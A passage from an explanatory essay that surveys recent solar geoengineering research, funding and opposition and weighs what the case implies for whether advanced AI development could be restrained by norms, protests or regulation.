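| Arctic sea ice | Pump seawater onto the ice in winter to thicken it | Began in northern Canada in January |
| Clouds over the Great Barrier Reef | Spray seawater to make clouds more reflective | Continues earlier Australian work |
| Clouds near Britain | Spray seawater in bursts of 5 to 10 minutes | Will not begin before 2028, and needs more funding |
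| Fog in Britain | Charge droplets using electrodes on small drones | Equipment tests in winter 2026; experiment possible in winter 2027 |
| Mineral dust in the stratosphere | Expose milligram samples inside a container on a glider, then return them to a laboratory | No site chosen |

Only the last of these concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, and the team will not release any material. The team would learn how minerals such as limestone age at that height, but not how a plume spreads. ARIA requires an independent environmental and legal assessment, engagement with local people, and a review by an oversight committee before any experiment begins. In April 2026 the stratospheric project and both British cloud and fog projects were still in the first phase of planning, according to Symes's *Exploring Climate Cooling* (2026).

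Opponents have therefore not kept a large government from funding outdoor research, although a strong version of Heninger's argument implies that they would. They may still have influenced what researchers propose. ARIA's stratospheric experiment is much more modest than SCoPEx, and the agency says it does not fund research to facilitate deployment. Whether the glider flies will be better evidence of opponents' influence than the funding announcement.

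### More money and new opponents

Funding has grown since 2020, with philanthropists providing an increasing share, according to SRM360's overview. It almost tripled in 2025 alone, as Chalmin, in *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, reports. By 2026 Stardust's investors had put in more than any single government or philanthropist. SRM360's *What’s New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* gives these totals for money already spent or committed:

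| Funder | Total (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| Stardust's investors | 75.0 |
| UK government | 64.2 |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | 50.0 |
| Simons Foundation | 50.0 |
| US government | 26.5 |
| Australian government | 22.6 |

The British figure is lower than ARIA's full budget of $77.2 million because ARIA has not allocated all of the money and some of its projects, such as thickening sea ice, fall outside SRM360's definition. Britain accounts for 94% of the government money that SRM360 could find for 2026 onwards, while the United States has committed less than $400,000. Little is known about China's plans.

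This growth in funding weakens Heninger's claim that sceptical climate scientists keep money out of the field. Foundations and venture capitalists can ignore those scientists' advice, and a single willing agency was enough to greatly increase public funding. But public funding comes almost entirely from Britain, which suggests that most governments still have little interest, as the explanations based on weak incentives and fear of conflict would predict.

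Attitudes among researchers and environmental groups are also changing. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed the call for a non-use agreement, which would end public funding for research. The field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Some environmentalists now want to regulate research rather than stop it. In *Global Partners Announce New Platform to Put Research Governance Principles into Practice*, for example, NRDC announced a joint effort to draw up a charter for research.

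In the United States, the most active opposition has moved to state legislatures. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. By July 2026, legislators in 38 states had introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification since 2023, and three states had adopted bans, according to a University of Houston report that Solar Geoengineering Updates summarises. SRM360 notes that the bills often confuse solar geoengineering with cloud seeding, a decades-old method of influencing rain, and with the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory about aircraft. A conservative group called The GeoFight is also preparing lawsuits.

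These opponents have little in common with the climate scientists and environmental groups in Heninger's account, and many don't worry that geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions. But they are making outdoor research harder. The Houston paper recommends permits instead of bans, because a blanket ban can stop a small experiment as easily as a deployment.

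## Whether the case tells us anything about restraining AI

Heninger writes in his AI Impacts case study that tempting but unused technologies such as geoengineering suggest human-level AI could be feasible and still not be built. He doesn't say how likely that is. One good example of a valuable technology that people could have used and didn't refutes the idea that every such technology will inevitably be used. But it can't show whether restraint would work against companies that already earn billions of dollars from the technology.

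### Similarities and takeaways

Heninger lists five similarities between geoengineering and AI research, but says there are also important differences. For both, the potential benefits to the world are probably orders of magnitude greater than the direct costs. One actor could do something with global consequences, and governance is unclear or doesn't exist. He expects the cost of building human-level AI to limit the number of actors, though countries smaller than the very largest could still afford it. Economic growth and technical progress could make both technologies affordable for more actors, although aircraft are not getting cheaper as quickly as computers.

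The comparison of benefits and costs is less helpful than it looks, because a country that cooled the planet would keep very little of the benefit, while an AI company can charge its customers. The point that a single actor could go ahead alone is more useful, because it means that everyone capable of doing so has to hold back. Everyone capable of stratospheric aerosol injection has held back without a treaty, but possibly because none of them wanted it much.

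Heninger draws four lessons:

- Stopping the research can be enough to keep a technology out of use.
- One prestigious scientist can end a taboo on a subject.
- The prevailing view among scientists influences which work gets money.
- A few campaigners can halt a particular experiment.

Unlike the other lessons, the one about the taboo concerns how restraint ended. If Heninger is right that Crutzen's 2006 editorial opened up the field, one prestigious person was able to end a norm that had held for decades. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrain AI with a similar taboo.

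### Social norms

Korzekwa expects the power of social norms to carry over to AI better than anything else in the three case studies. He guesses that if Pfizer had deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. He says an oil executive who paid to spray the stratosphere to protect his business would sound like a Bond villain. Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations the same way. In April 2023 he thought people did not yet see it this way, though the public seemed ready to support concrete limits.

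Heninger has several doubts about whether the case applies to AI. One is that the norm against geoengineering worked by making the topic taboo among researchers while the field was very young. AI already had a large body of research and many people who had built careers on it.

In medicine and nuclear power, by contrast, norms work by making people obey regulations, so someone first has to write regulations that correctly separate what is allowed from what is not. That is hard for something as loosely defined as AI. It soon becomes obvious that a company is building a reactor, but an inspector might struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

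Korzekwa also worries about how much failure the world could tolerate. The danger from most past technologies grew as people built more of them, so someone who fears nuclear waste will probably consider two power plants about twice as bad as one. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a level of restraint that counts as a success for nuclear power would be inadequate for AI.

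Geoengineering resembles AI more closely than nuclear power does, in that one country's programme would affect everyone. Small projects such as SATAN and Make Sunsets have broken the norm against geoengineering, and their releases were harmless only because they were tiny. Whether similar breaches of a norm against AI would be harmless depends on how large a project has to be before it becomes dangerous.

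### Universities and companies

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), an essay on whether protests have ever restrained a technology, contains the most detailed attempt to apply the case to AI. Harrison had taken part in AI protests and spent only a few hours on each historical example. He compares technologies by who was developing them and why, and by what motivated their opponents.

Harrison estimates that public advocacy raised the probability of SCoPEx's cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points, and that of SPICE's by 10 to 30. These are one person's rough judgements, and he revised his definition of the measure after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that the original overstated the influence of protests. The higher estimate for SCoPEx does fit the history, since the SPICE team, unlike the SCoPEx team, had a patent problem of its own.

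Heninger found two encouraging lessons for AI campaigners. The possible harms of solar geoengineering are remote and uncertain, much like those of advanced AI, yet the SCoPEx experiment attracted extensive press coverage. Many reports told a simple story of Indigenous people against a powerful American university backed by Bill Gates. The coalition opposing the experiment was also broad, including the Saami Council, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and a Swedish conservation society.

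Both cancelled experiments were university projects. Harrison argues that universities are more sensitive to public pressure than large companies with heavy investments to protect. Make Sunsets was a business, but it had raised only $750,000 when he wrote, while AI companies had raised billions. He concludes that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated AI research.

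Michael Dello, who commented on the essay in November 2023, thought geoengineering was nevertheless the most applicable of its examples. People were already using nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and genetically modified crops before anyone tried to restrict them. He wrote that it might be too late to restrict human-level AI once people start using it, so they would have to refuse it beforehand, as they did with geoengineering. Harrison agreed about the timing but replied that AI's commercial incentives look more like those behind fossil fuels or modified crops.

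None of these cases is a precedent for refusing a profitable technology early. People refused geoengineering early, but nobody was earning much from it then. Harrison's commercial examples show resistance to profitable industries, but only after the products were in use.

### The profit objection

Harrison and Korzekwa point to particular differences between geoengineering and AI. Mikhail Samin's objection, posted under Harrison's essay in December 2023, applies to restraint in general. He argues that AI companies expect enormous profits and have access to enough capital to spend potentially tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that none of the protest movements in the essay faced corporations willing to do that. He also believes that policymakers see AI as uniquely important for competitiveness, and he doesn't think this was clearly true of any of the other technologies.

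If those premises hold, a campaigner who copies the movements against nuclear power or genetically modified crops could learn the wrong lessons and even do harm. Samin compares AI to railways. He would like policymakers to see AI more as they saw CFCs, but thinks this would require a clear scientific consensus that AI threatens human survival.

Harrison disputed the premise about lobbying by distinguishing what an industry could spend from what it does spend. He estimated that the entire technology sector spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, with only part of that from AI, and thought this was comparable to what biotechnology companies had spent. Samin replied that technology lobbying in the United States came to $957 million in 2023. The two roughly agree on the amounts but disagree about whether AI companies would spend far more if a government seriously threatened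 to stop them, which past spending can't settle.

Harrison had a better counterexample on the size of the stakes. A 2010 German law extending the lives of nuclear plants offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits, but the government reversed the policy after Fukushima the following year. He also pointed out that some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons uniquely important for national security, but Sweden gave up its weapons programme. He accepted that AI might matter more strategically than any of his examples.

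The commercial stakes have grown much larger since that exchange. In October 2023 Harrison valued Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, at about $5 billion. By 2025 its revenue was running at several billion dollars a year. Korzekwa had already noted in April 2023 that Microsoft had recently put $10 billion into OpenAI, another leading developer. That is more than 130 times the total Stardust's investors have put into solar geoengineering.

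A company with that much at stake has a strong reason to resist a halt, whether or not it is making a profit yet.

No company lost revenue when SPICE and SCoPEx ended, so the geoengineering case is not evidence against this objection, and Samin could still be entirely right about AI.

How quickly a technology can be built and turn a profit may matter as much as its size. Heninger returned to his three cases in October 2023 in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a post arguing that regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on. One commenter replied that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build and even longer to break even, which makes it hard to win support for the investment. The commenter argued that strict regulation would have been harder to pass if a plant took one year to build and two to pay for itself. A developer can train and release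 an AI system within a year, and the commenter expected it to break even a few years later. A geoengineering programme would also be slow, because it needs a new aircraft before it can begin.

### Heninger's replies

In the same post, Heninger accepts that AI may differ from other technologies. Researchers can work on it remotely, anyone can transmit a finished system as software, and simple economic models suggest that powerful AI would greatly benefit whoever adopts it. He does not think any of these differences makes regulation impossible.

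Heninger responds that policymakers have only been told about the economic gains and do not know whether they are real. To them, he argues, the promises of human-level AI look much like the hype around other technologies, some of which failed. His example is Project Excalibur, an American scheme that promised to destroy dozens of Soviet missiles as they launched but turned out to be infeasible.

In a reply, one commenter made a similar point. The commenter suggested that few policymakers believed AI could bring economic growth of more than 20% within ten years, and that many might expect it to add about one percentage point to growth rates. That incentive would be similar in size to those for other technologies that governments have rejected. As evidence, the commenter noted that a British strategy document mentioned AI 15 times, nuclear 43 times and cyber 45 times.

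This was a reasonable reading of governments in 2023, but it has become weaker. A government can still doubt that human-level AI will transform the economy, but it can now see that AI brings in money. The argument never applied to the companies and their investors, who are betting on their own forecasts whether or not governments agree.

Heninger's points about enforcement depend less on people's beliefs. At several stages of the supply chain for advanced AI, only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work, so regulators would need to make only a few companies comply. Leading models also need a lot of computing power, which is expensive and easy to track, so most proposed regulations focus on hardware. As for researchers who move abroad, he notes that a state can enforce its laws based on where people live as well as where they work, and that the United States interprets its jurisdiction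 broadly.

This partly answers Korzekwa's worry about data centres that look alike, since a regulator could track the chips without knowing what each one was doing. Tracking chips would fail if better algorithms allowed someone to build a dangerous system with little hardware. Heninger expects a long pause to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because money and talent would move to other industries.

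Another commenter complained that Heninger's list of stopped technologies left out failed attempts at restraint, such as the prohibition of alcohol, the war on drugs, efforts to stop online piracy and China's attempt to keep silk production to itself. The commenter thought all of the restricted activities were easier to do undetected and with limited resources than nuclear power. Training a leading AI model is also hard to do secretly or with limited resources, but copying a finished model is more like online piracy. Heninger himself argues that it is much easier to prevent innovation than to prevent the spread of something that already exists.

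None of these replies relies much on geoengineering. Heninger includes it among the long pauses that existing institutions have achieved, and says that opposition "has prevented even research from being done". That overstates his own case study, in which the taboo on publishing had ended years earlier. Grouping geoengineering with the other pauses also obscures a difference in method. No law forbade the SCoPEx flight, and nobody stopped it by controlling the supply of balloons or calcium carbonate. Heninger proposes formal regulation of the AI industry, for which nuclear power is much better evidence.

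### Is AI inevitable?

Some people reject the search for precedents. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies spread by default. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually had to adopt what they had refused. On this view, geoengineering just has not been deployed yet.

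Harrison replies that the long run can be very long, since Suleyman's own examples lasted for centuries. Even a short pause might be vital if it gave people time to make AI safe. Harrison also doubts that electricity and the printing press are the right comparison, because individual tinkerers developed them, while a handful of very large companies are building advanced AI amid competition between the United States and China. The small number of companies supports his argument, since a government can find and regulate a few firms more easily than scattered inventors, but the competition between states weakens it by giving each government a reason not to restrain AI first.

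Hindsight may also make restraint look rarer than it is. One reader of Harrison's essay suggested that people overlook successful protests because the technology later seems to have been doomed anyway. Harrison agreed, and quoted the observation that when a state rejects an important technology because of its risks or costs, people may later conclude that it was never viable. If no country ever deploys geoengineering, historians could easily say likewise that it was always a bad idea, and there will be no experimental results to prove them wrong.

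### When the technology is already on sale

Heninger's lesson about research changes most once a technology is in use. Blocking the SCoPEx experiment could help prevent deployment because there was nothing yet to deploy. AI companies already sell their products, so a ban on research would leave existing systems in place and could only stop more capable ones. That might still help a lot if the main danger comes from systems not yet built. Restricting sales instead is a less certain way to slow development. Limits on building nuclear plants held back nuclear technology, but Korzekwa thinks developers may be able to make progress towards dangerous AI with little deployment.

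Small groups can probably still block individual AI projects, but each victory would achieve less. SCoPEx was almost the only experiment of its kind, so when its opponents stopped it, almost none were left. If campaigners stopped one AI company's project, the company could move it elsewhere and its competitors would carry on.

Scientific opinion also has much less influence over funding for AI than it had over funding for geoengineering. Heninger's climate scientists could influence the public agencies that provided most of their field's money, whereas AI companies raise money from investors and customers. Scientists might have more effect through regulation. In Harrison's account of CFCs, scientists advising American government departments pushed for a stricter treaty, and environmental groups helped by publicising the danger. But by the late 1980s DuPont, a leading CFC producer, could expect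 to earn more from substitutes. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for the most advanced AI models, so their makers are much less likely to welcome a phase-out.

Harrison considers genetically modified crops perhaps the best comparison for a technology that is already making money. They had strong commercial backing and had caused no disaster, yet European opinion turned against them between 1996 and 1999, and governments stopped approving new ones. In the United States, biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Europe now grows about 0.1 million hectares of these crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

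So campaigners can beat a profitable industry, at least in one region. Whether a regional victory would be enough for AI depends on the region. Heninger argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that such a cluster typically does not just move to another country when regulation destroys it. If he is right, strict rules in the United States would slow AI far more than the same rules in a country with no leading developer. But companies like Anthropic also have the most revenue to defend in the United States.
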